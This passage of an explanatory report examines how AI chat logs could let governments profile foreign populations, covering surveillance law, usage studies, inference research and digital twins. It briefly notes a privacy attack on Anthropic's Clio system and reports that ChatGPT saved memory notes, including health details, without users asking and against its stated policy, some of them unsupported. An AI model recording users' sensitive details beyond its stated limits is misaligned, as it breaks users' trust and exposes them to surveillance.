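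Someone who has the weights can try to remove the slant. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on questions about some 300 topics censored in China and published a version that answered them. Users of the DeepSeek app can't do this. The operator of a hosted service can also change its answers at any time, or give different users different answers based on what it has learned about them. A developer that has released its weights can't control the answers given by copies already downloaded, or see how people react to them.

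### Chinese models inside American companies

Official concern in Washington has moved towards the downloaded models. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation that examined three American companies (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor). The committees concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that much of this use is hard to track.

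The chairmen compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen argued that a model may be harder to remove than a radio mast, because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products whose users may never learn where it came from.

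The committees worry about dependence on Chinese suppliers, about developers' priorities shaping how a model works, and about powerful hacking tools becoming available to anyone. They warned that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks by itself. They also argued that Chinese developers copied much of their progress from American models by collecting those models' answers on a large scale.

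These dangers don't depend on collecting anything from users. If Airbnb runs a Chinese model on American servers to answer its guests, the model's developer doesn't receive the guests' messages. That removes the first of the four steps by which an assistant's records could lead to harm, but the model can still slant what it tells a guest about Taiwan. A government that wanted to prevent Chinese companies from learning what Americans think would restrict the app first, but to prevent dependence or slanted answers it would also have to deal with the model's weights. The committees' investigation was mainly about dependence and slanted answers.

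### Has the Chinese state read the chats?

No public evidence shows that a Chinese agency has used chat logs from DeepSeek or any other assistant to profile individuals or model a foreign population. The closest is an allegation from June 2025, when a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with China's surveillance apparatus. The official did not explain how the United States knew this, and the government has not published any proof. A year later, Homeland Security's case against DeepSeek described only what the Chinese authorities could do.

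The lack of evidence that an agency has obtained DeepSeek's logs is only mildly reassuring, because an agency that had them would keep quiet about it and could require the company to do the same. But the logs are poorly suited to modeling the populations of China's rivals, because few people in North America or Europe use the assistant. A population model built from them would probably work best for countries already friendly to China, such as Belarus and Russia.

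People outside the Chinese state could also gain access to DeepSeek users' chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could access without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek closed off access soon after Wiz reported the problem, but it is not known whether anyone else had found the database first.

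## American assistants used abroad

Outside the United States and China, the foreign company that holds people's chats is usually American. ChatGPT has more than 100 million weekly users in India, its largest market abroad, according to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*. American companies publish studies of their users' chats, which give outsiders some idea of how much an operator can learn from them.

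### How Clio sorts a million chats

Anthropic, which makes Claude, analyses its users' chats with a system it described in *Clio* (2024). Its staff wanted to know what people use Claude for, and to spot misuse, without reading private conversations themselves.

First, a language model writes a short description of one feature of each chat, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details. The pension question from the railway engineer in Lyon might become "asks how resigning early affects a pension". The software then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups descriptions with similar numbers. A model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats, because a very unusual request could identify one person. Finally, another model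 grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. These protections can fail, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information from Clio's output.

Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations and found that the main uses were coding, writing and research. It also found that people writing in Japanese asked about elder care and ageing populations more often than other users did. This is a modest finding about concerns in Japan, and Anthropic obtained it without surveying anyone.

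*Clio* lists "group privacy violations" among the remaining risks, meaning that aggregated data could expose something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members. Anthropic thought this unlikely. But discarding groups of fewer than 50 chats does not hide a worry that 50,000 people share, and modeling a population requires knowing such widely shared worries.

Anthropic's later studies are more detailed. Its *India Country Brief* (2026) draws on about a million chats worldwide, 5.8% of them from India. A similar brief on Australia compares the country's states, and the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) tracks usage hour by hour. These studies are mostly about work, but an operator could use the same method to track questions about fuel shortages or conscription.

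OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a similar 2025 study, in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. Software classified the messages so that the researchers did not have to read them. About 73% had nothing to do with work. Only 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection, but that is about 340 million messages a week, because ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were sending some 18 billion. The team also matched around 130,000 users to outside data on their jobs and education, in a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100. SCL had matched Facebook Likes to voter records in much the same way, but without such limits.

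OpenAI now publishes regular statistics by country. Its *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, from August 2026, includes age trends for 111 countries, and anyone can download the data. A foreign ministry could use these tables, although only OpenAI has the chats behind them.

### Eighty thousand interviews in a week

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking set questions and then follow-ups of its own. In one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. They knew that Anthropic would use their answers for research, and the company removed identifying details before its researchers analysed the answers. Claude then sorted the answers by subject.

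Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is in effect an international opinion survey run by an assistant. It found that 17% of Western Europeans mentioned surveillance or privacy as a worry, compared with 7% of East Asians. Some answers were more sensitive. One Ukrainian said Claude had helped him learn to program and get a job that exempted him from mobilisation. An intelligence service studying Ukraine's willingness to fight would be interested in a few thousand answers like his.

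The survey has obvious weaknesses. All respondents already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. About 23,000 respondents were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, but only about 2,000 were in sub-Saharan Africa, so the samples for many countries are too small to draw many conclusions from.

Anthropic's interview project was far easier to run than the US Army's Project Camelot. Anthropic needed no local partners to interview people in Chile, including a former butcher it quotes, who started a business with AI. It could use the same tool to ask about pensions or the army, though users might wonder why an AI company wanted to know.

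### Section 702

American intelligence agencies get foreigners' data from American companies mainly through Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It allows them to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the data. The agencies then choose the targets themselves and direct companies to hand over the messages linked to, say, a target's email address.

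A target doesn't have to be a suspected spy or terrorist. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) gives the legal definition of foreign intelligence, which includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to "the conduct of the foreign affairs of the United States". That could cover what a French trade official types into ChatGPT while preparing for tariff talks.

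No public record shows whether agencies have used Section 702 to get chats from an AI assistant. The law probably allows this. In 2024 Congress extended the law to almost any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, except places such as hotels and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, told Congress that the change covered "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

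Section 702 is better suited to profiling individuals than to modelling a population. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Even if all of them used ChatGPT, they would make up about three in every 10,000 of its weekly users. Because agencies have to choose each target, the law is not suited to demanding a random sample of a million French chats.

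OpenAI could produce such a sample if a valid order required it. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered the company to give 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, to news publishers suing it over copyright. That was a private lawsuit, and the publishers wanted to search the chats for copies of their articles.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey existing orders until they run out. The court reportedly approved the latest set in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

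The Trump administration wants Congress to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees also want to renew it before the new Congress arrives in January. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), but this was still unsettled in early December. Opponents want the government to get a warrant before it searches the collected data for Americans' messages. Under that rule, the agencies could still search the French official's messages without a warrant.

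### What PRISM collected

Agencies have used this law on a large scale before. In June 2013 The Guardian and The Washington Post published slides they had obtained from Edward Snowden, a contractor, about PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme. The slides named nine services that supplied data, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Yahoo and Apple. Early reports said the NSA had direct access to the companies' servers, which the companies denied. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, later described a more limited process in which the government sent companies specific addresses and received the messages linked to them.

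PRISM still produced a great deal of data. According to a 2011 surveillance court opinion, the government collected more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 91% of them from providers. In 2014 The Washington Post examined a large set of intercepted conversations that Snowden had provided and found that nine out of ten account holders were not targets but had only been in contact with one or used the same chat room. Collecting chats with an assistant would catch fewer bystanders directly, because no second person takes part, but it would still catch the people users write about, such as the engineer's brother.

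A leak showed that Microsoft and Google, now two of the biggest operators of AI assistants, had to give a government large numbers of foreigners' private messages. No comparable leak has shown how much data Chinese agencies take from Chinese assistants.

### The CLOUD Act and servers in Europe

American criminal investigators can also obtain data stored abroad. In 2013 prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires providers subject to American law to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored.

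| | Section 702 | CLOUD Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Foreign intelligence | Criminal investigation |
| Possible targets | Foreigners outside the United States | Anyone whose data is relevant to a case |
| Court's role | Reviews the rules once a year | In practice, a judge issues a warrant for the contents of an account |
| Status in December 2026 | Expired; existing orders run until March 2027 | In force |

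Investigators already ask for AI chats. In October 2025, Forbes reported that federal investigators in a child abuse case had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts, which Forbes believed was the first warrant of its kind. Such requests concern particular suspects, so the government is unlikely to learn much about a foreign population from them.

OpenAI and other American companies offer some business customers storage in Europe. This can simplify compliance with European rules, but American law still applies, because the CLOUD Act covers whoever controls the data, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never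 happened.

Section 702 may work similarly. Stephen Vladeck, an American law professor, advised Germany's data protection authorities in 2021 that the provision could apply to data American companies hold abroad.

A company can face conflicting obligations under two legal systems. The GDPR does not recognise a foreign court's demand for data merely because it is valid in that court's country. The CLOUD Act lets a company challenge an order that conflicts with the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the EU has been negotiating one since 2019.

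### From Schrems II to Latombe

The EU Court of Justice has twice found that American law does not protect Europeans' data well enough. After Snowden's disclosures, Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged Facebook's transfers of his data from Ireland to the United States. The court struck down the first transatlantic data agreement, Safe Harbour, in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. In the second judgment, known as Schrems II, it found that American surveillance went further than strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court.

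President Joe Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that limits surveillance to what is "necessary" and "proportionate". The order also set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear foreigners' complaints. On 10 July 2023 the European Commission accepted these changes and approved a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework. American companies that join can receive Europeans' data without further safeguards. Wery (2023) predicted in *Voici pourquoi le mécanisme de transfert des données vers les USA* that the Court of Justice would probably annul this agreement too.

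The framework has survived so far. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, argued that the new review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The EU's General Court rejected both arguments on 3 September 2025. It noted that the review court's judges have protection against dismissal, and held that a court can review bulk collection afterwards. But it considered the situation as it stood in July 2023, before President Donald Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The board is supposed to check that agencies follow Biden's order, and the removals left it without enough members to take decisions.

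Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice and was still waiting for its ruling in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld Trump's firing, without cause, of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework. Europe's data protection authorities asked the European Commission in July to review the framework, and Schrems is preparing another challenge. American and European officials told a conference in November that the Supreme Court's ruling had no practical effect on the framework, which more than 3,700 organisations use.

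The case affects chat data because OpenAI and Anthropic serve Europeans through Irish companies, and passing the chats to an American parent counts as a transfer. If the framework were struck down, they could use standard contracts instead, but they would then have to show that American law adequately protects the data. Chinese services struggle to show this for Chinese law.

A ruling against the framework probably wouldn't quickly stop chats from being sent to the United States. After Schrems II, the Irish regulator took almost three years to order Meta to stop sending Facebook data there, and the new framework was in place before Meta's deadline to comply.

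### What other governments have done

Some governments have told their staff not to use American assistants. In January 2025 India's finance ministry told employees not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, because of the risk to confidential documents. In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features on members' work devices, because some of them send data to outside servers.

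Limits on use by the general public have been rarer. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there in March 2023, almost two years before it acted against DeepSeek. OpenAI restored the service within about a month, after giving users more information and a way to keep their chats out of training.

Governments are also paying for domestic models. India approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion in 2024, and a year later chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model. South Korea picked five teams in August 2025 to compete for state support. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the French company Mistral. These projects have aims besides privacy, such as better support for local languages and less dependence on American suppliers. Most people in these countries who use an assistant still use an American one.

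China restricts American assistants the most. It blocks ChatGPT, and its 2023 rules require public chatbots that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment. American companies also keep Chinese users out. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. As a result, American companies have few chats from mainland China, the country the US government would probably most like to understand.

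### Does American oversight protect foreigners?

The best argument for worrying less about American access is that courts, legislators and journalists can expose abuses and sometimes stop them. The American government publishes the number of Section 702 targets every year. In 2008, Yahoo went to the surveillance court to challenge an order issued under an earlier version of the law. It lost, but a Chinese company would have no comparable court. The public knows about PRISM because American and British newspapers could report on it.

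These protections make secret misuse harder, but most exist to protect Americans. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not protect a foreigner's property abroad. The FBI counted 7,413 searches of Section 702 data for Americans' information in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, but it publishes no such count for searches about Indians or Brazilians.

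The debate over renewing Section 702 is also mostly about Americans. In a fact sheet, House Intelligence Committee Democrats defend the law by pointing to more than 50 reforms meant to "strengthen protections for Americans' civil liberties". On the other side, the privacy group EPIC (2026) cites a recent court ruling that found significant problems involving Americans' constitutional rights.

Europeans can complain to the Data Protection Review Court, but it does not tell people whether they were under surveillance, and a president could abolish it by revoking Biden's executive order. It takes complaints only from people in countries that the attorney general has approved, which include the EU members and Britain but not India or Brazil.

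Journalists may also expose an operation too late to help the people it targeted. Reuters revealed in June 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine. The campaign had ended about three years earlier and is not known to have used chat data.

American oversight probably makes large-scale abuse less likely than it is in China, but the risk to an individual also depends on which government is interested in them. A Uyghur exile in Paris has more to fear from DeepSeek than from ChatGPT, while a French official preparing for trade talks with Washington should probably be more careful with ChatGPT.

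## What chat histories reveal about their users

A government that obtains people's chats still has to work out what kind of people wrote them. Some users state their age, religion or job. It is less obvious what software can guess about everyone else, especially from logs stripped of names and personal statements.

The most direct test so far is *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, by Zaman and Garimella (2026) at Rutgers University. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, then had a language model guess who these people were and compared its guesses with survey records.

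### How the study worked

The researchers recruited participants through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Participants exported their entire ChatGPT history, uploaded the file and filled in a short survey. The records included each person's age, gender and country.

The researchers then used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to find messages in which users described themselves, such as "as a single mother" or "I am 25", and removed them. They had the same model guess each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages, with a short explanation. The first guess used the earliest 5% of those messages, the next used the earliest 10%, and so on up to all of them.

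Using the same model to filter the chats and to infer facts about users was sensible, because the model could only use clues that it had already judged safe. But the filter looked only for self-description. It left in the language people wrote in, their slang and any prices in local currency. Writing in Portuguese, for example, is almost enough to reveal where a Brazilian user lives.

### What people volunteered

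Before any filtering, 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. A quarter of those messages concerned work or education, 19% habits and lifestyle, and 12% mood or personality. Only 1.5% expressed political views, or about one in 200 of all messages. Half the users had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history, and disclosures continued at a fairly even rate after that.

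The 34.5% figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers told the model to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. A question about a neighbour's illness could therefore count as a fact about the user's own health.

### How good the guesses were

The study measures the guesses with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly adds other people to it. The model correctly identified 181 of the 360 women in the study, or 50% (its recall). Of the 237 people it labelled as women, 76% were women (its precision). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men. Weighted F1 averages the groups in proportion to their size, which gives 0.76 for gender.

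| | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted F1, language model | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Weighted F1, simpler program using word counts and writing style | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Weighted F1, always giving the commonest answer | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Share of people the language model got right | 81% | 76% | 52% |
| Share right by always giving the commonest answer | 43% | 66% | 40% |

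Llama's results were impressive for country but less so for gender and age. It identified gender correctly for about 76% of participants, but answering "male" every time would have been right for about 66%. For age, it barely beat the simpler program, although that program had learned from other participants' answers and Llama had not.

Zaman and Garimella also report that, among users the model ultimately classified correctly, the first 5% of a chat history was typically enough to identify country and gender. Across all users, its accuracy on country rose from 59% with the first 5% of messages to 81% with all of them. But for Brazilians, it fell from 94% with a quarter of their messages to 81% with the full history.

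Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, and current models are much more capable. A state using one would probably exceed these scores.

### Whom the model got wrong

The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It failed to identify the right country for 89 of the 190 Pakistanis and 51 of the 206 Nigerians. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

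Of the model's 200 errors in identifying country, 113 named the United States or Britain. Most of the others mislabeled someone from one of the other three countries as Indian. The paper's introduction says half the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians were misread "as American or British", but that would be about 140 people, more than the 113 the paper counted.

The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions. The model took technical questions as a sign that the user was male and Western, fluent English as a sign that the user was American, and an interest in modern software as a sign that the user was young. A language model's stated reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer, but these are consistent with its errors.

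These errors would distort a population model because they don't cancel out. A foreign analyst who obtained the logs and trusted the model's labels would think that 22% of the users were women, instead of 34%. She would also count many of the women who ask about Linux or corporate finance as men. The users labeled as women would then look less technical than the women really are, so the data would seem to confirm the stereotype that caused the error.

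Her picture of Pakistan would leave out many of its engineers with good English, who may be just the people a foreign state wants to understand. If users over 45 were worried about their pensions, she would attribute that worry to people in their twenties and thirties.

She could correct some of the totals if she also had survey answers from a sample of users. These would show her that the model labels 50.3% of women and 8.0% of men as women. If w is the true share of women, then the share of users labeled as women is 22.4% = 50.3% × w + 8.0% × (1 − w), so w is 34%. This corrects the count, but she still wouldn't know which of the users labeled as men are women, or what those women think.

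An assistant's operator can usually tell a user's country from their internet address and may have their age and phone number from the account, so it has less need to guess these details from chats. Errors in guessing a user's country are mainly a problem for someone who has bought, stolen or otherwise obtained chat logs without the account details. The operator doesn't have a user's politics, religion, income or character on file.

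### Chats compared with searches and videos

Zaman and Garimella could test some of those traits for 212 of the Indian participants. These people also donated their Google and YouTube histories and answered questions about their religion, education, income and vote in the 2024 general election. For the vote, the model had to choose between the ruling party, the main opposition and any other party.

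| Weighted F1 | Age bracket | Education | Vote in 2024 | Gender | Religion | Monthly income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

ChatGPT histories best predicted age, education and voting, while searches best predicted the other three. With only 212 people, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. The gap on religion is larger, and an obvious explanation is that people search YouTube for particular prayers and rituals.

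The paper gives no baselines for this group, which makes some of the scores look better than they are. Men made up 174 of the 212, so answering "male" every time would have scored 0.74 on gender. India is about 80% Hindu, and in a group with that mix, answering "Hindu" every time would score 0.71, the same as the model's score from the chats.

The voting score of 0.52 may be more meaningful than it looks. The ruling party won about 37% of the national vote in 2024, so if the participants voted like the rest of the country, guessing that party every time would score only 0.20. The higher score suggests that the participants' chats contained some information about their politics. But the participants were not typical Indians and may have voted differently.

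The model found none of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four histories, so the failure is probably due more to the model than to chats.

The sample was also unusual. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which describes people recruited in the same four countries through Clickworker, reports that 77% of the Indians and 76% of the Pakistanis were men, with median ages of 25 and 24. All the participants were active ChatGPT users who agreed to hand over their entire history for payment, and people with chats they wanted to keep private probably declined. The results may not apply to people who are older, poorer or less comfortable in English.

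### Politics, values and personality

Researchers were guessing traits from public posts well before they had chat logs to study. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues tested language models on Reddit posts. According to the summary of this line of work in *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), the models inferred sensitive personal details nearly as well as people could, at a fraction of the cost.

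Posts about non-political subjects can also reveal party loyalty. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats by their non-political Reddit comments. It scored 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5. Posts about religion or economics revealed more about party loyalty than posts about sport or music.

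That is much better than the 0.52 for Indian voters, but the task was easier because there were only two possible answers and the Reddit users were committed partisans whose comments had won approval in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The score fell to 0.69 on a debating website where users had only stated their party.

People seldom discuss politics with AI assistants. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations, and most of it was practical, such as requests for information or help with a draft. An analyst would often have to infer a user's politics from conversations about other subjects.

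In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had two models describe the political views of 38 American students based on two weeks of their real chats, then asked the students how accurate the descriptions were. 71% of the students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4's. Both models worked from the same chats, so the choice of model clearly mattered.

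An assistant can also infer a user's politics during a conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including DeepSeek's, and asked each system to place the user's politics on a scale from 0 to 10. The systems could infer the user's general ideology, though the scripts made this fairly easy because the imaginary users had revealed their politics in small talk.

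A model's inferences about users' values are harder to check. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then compared the model's estimates of 19 values with a standard questionnaire. The two agreed moderately, but the model overestimated how much people cared about independence and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. Twenty people are too few to establish a general pattern, but if the same errors held across a whole country, a foreign analyst relying on such estimates would think its people less conservative than they are.

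The evidence on personality is mixed, and results seem to depend heavily on how the conversation goes. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reports an average correlation of 0.44 between inferred and real traits when the chatbot steered the conversation towards personality, and 0.22 in a more natural chat. If traits and predictions follow a bell curve, the model would correctly say whether someone is above or below average on a trait 65% of the time in the first case and 57% in the second. An operator that wanted better profiles could therefore have its assistant ask more questions.

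Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, studied real ChatGPT logs from 668 people. They trained a small language model to sort users into three levels of each personality trait, and it beat random guessing in several cases but not all. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, the model's highest accuracy was 61%. Its accuracy improved with longer chat histories, but it did poorly on conscientiousness, Desmarais reports.

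*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested language models on transcripts of 555 real interviews. Even the best model's estimates of how outgoing the interviewees were had practically no correlation with how they rated themselves. Overall, ordinary chats don't seem to reveal personality any better than Facebook Likes did.

### What assistants remember

AI assistants with a memory feature already build partial profiles of their users. ChatGPT saves short notes about a user and consults them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 users, mostly Europeans and Americans. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the notes without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% recorded something psychological, usually a wish or a goal. One note described a user's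 fear of failure over career decisions.

OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. Yet about a third of the participants had health information in their notes.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that, among 1,057 people from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, ChatGPT had saved 7,051 notes on 766 of them. It saved 95% of the notes without an explicit request. The paper classifies 41% of the notes as health disclosures, but most of these gave only background such as age or occupation. The model that classified the notes rated 82% of all of them as posing no health privacy risk.

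Most notes are accurate, but Dash and colleagues judged that about 9% had little or no support in what the user had said. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT also recorded passing symptoms as lasting conditions. If the railway engineer in Lyon asked about one bad week of drinking, a note might describe him as a heavy drinker for years.

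ChatGPT can also save political opinions to its memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up test accounts and stated views on subjects such as abortion and gun control. ChatGPT did not save a bare statement repeated ten times, but after a longer discussion it recorded that the user "strongly supports abortion rights". On another account, it saved nothing from eleven messages in favour of gun rights. Because it is hard to predict what ChatGPT will save, an analyst can infer little from a missing opinion.

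Saved notes are only part of what ChatGPT stores about a user. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025), a post on security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, relays an account of the summary that ChatGPT built from a user's past chats, with headings such as "Helpful User Insights". In 2026 OpenAI introduced a background process it calls "dreaming", which continually updates a picture of the user from many conversations.

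A chatbot's memory file, which summarizes a user's chats, is a more convenient target than the chats themselves because an intelligence officer can read it in a minute. The typical participant in Zaman and Hoque's study had sent ChatGPT 427 messages, which an officer would need time or software to make sense of.

### Why deleting names is not enough

Chats best reveal what people have to explain to get help, such as their work, studies, health and daily habits. They are also a strong indicator of a user's country and a less reliable one of gender. Income, votes and personality are much harder to infer, and older people are easy to miss altogether. Most of the traits that would be most useful for propaganda are therefore hard to learn from chats, but a recruiter looking for an engineer with debts may find one who has mentioned both the job and the debts.

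Chat histories reveal nearly as much about their users after names are removed. Anyone can already practise profiling users on public collections of anonymised chats. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) describes building personality profiles from two such collections, WildChat and LMSYS, whose users had not provided their chats for psychological assessment. It warns that the profiles are not reliable for individuals.

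The remaining text can also identify the user. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 of the interviews with scientists and linked six to specific publications, in some cases identifying the scientist. Scientists are easier to identify than most people because they publish their work under their own names. But *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can also connect large numbers of pseudonymous online accounts to real people, using tools that anyone can get.

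Properly protecting the engineer in Lyon would mean removing much more than his name and employer from his chats. A colleague might recognise him from the fault he described in the maintenance report, or from the combination of his job, retirement plans and blood test. Without those details the log would reveal much less about him, but it would also be of little use to a researcher studying what people ask an assistant.

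## Simulating a country's opinion with language models

To predict what a whole country would think of a new tax or a foreign blockade, researchers increasingly use synthetic respondents. A synthetic respondent is a language model told to answer survey questions as a described person would, for example a 58-year-old railway engineer from Lyon. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from detailed data about one real person.

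Simulated respondents are attractive to a foreign government because, unlike the Chileans whom Project Camelot needed, they can't refuse to answer questions or tell newspapers who is asking.

### From short descriptions to two-hour interviews

Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University popularised the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They turned the survey records of real American voters into short first-person descriptions and had GPT-3, an early language model, predict each person's vote. GPT-3 was usually right, but the descriptions included the person's party, which in the United States is nearly enough on its own to predict the vote.

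Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins from much richer material in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for roughly two hours each. The participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model information about each person and had it predict answers it had not seen. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

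| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics alone were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Predictions from the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

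The study's first version became famous for its 85% figure, which is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. This ratio makes the twins look better than they are. The best twins in the new version score 92% by the same measure, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%.

### A harder test

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested, in 19 new studies, whether twins also work on questions unlike those used to build them. The studies used twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They put the same new questions to the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

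The average correlation between a person's answer and their digital twin's was 0.20. If answers follow a bell curve, a twin's answer would correctly predict whether the person is above or below average 56% of the time. Synthetic respondents given only demographics reached 0.15. Correlations were lower on political questions.

The errors often didn't cancel out either. The twins' average answer differed from the real average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten randomly chosen people would be about as accurate.

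The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Suppose a fifth of a country strongly opposes a military base, a fifth strongly supports it and the rest don't care. Twins with too little variety might all give neutral answers. The average would be right, but the analyst would miss the strong opponents, who are the people that someone running an influence operation would most want to find.

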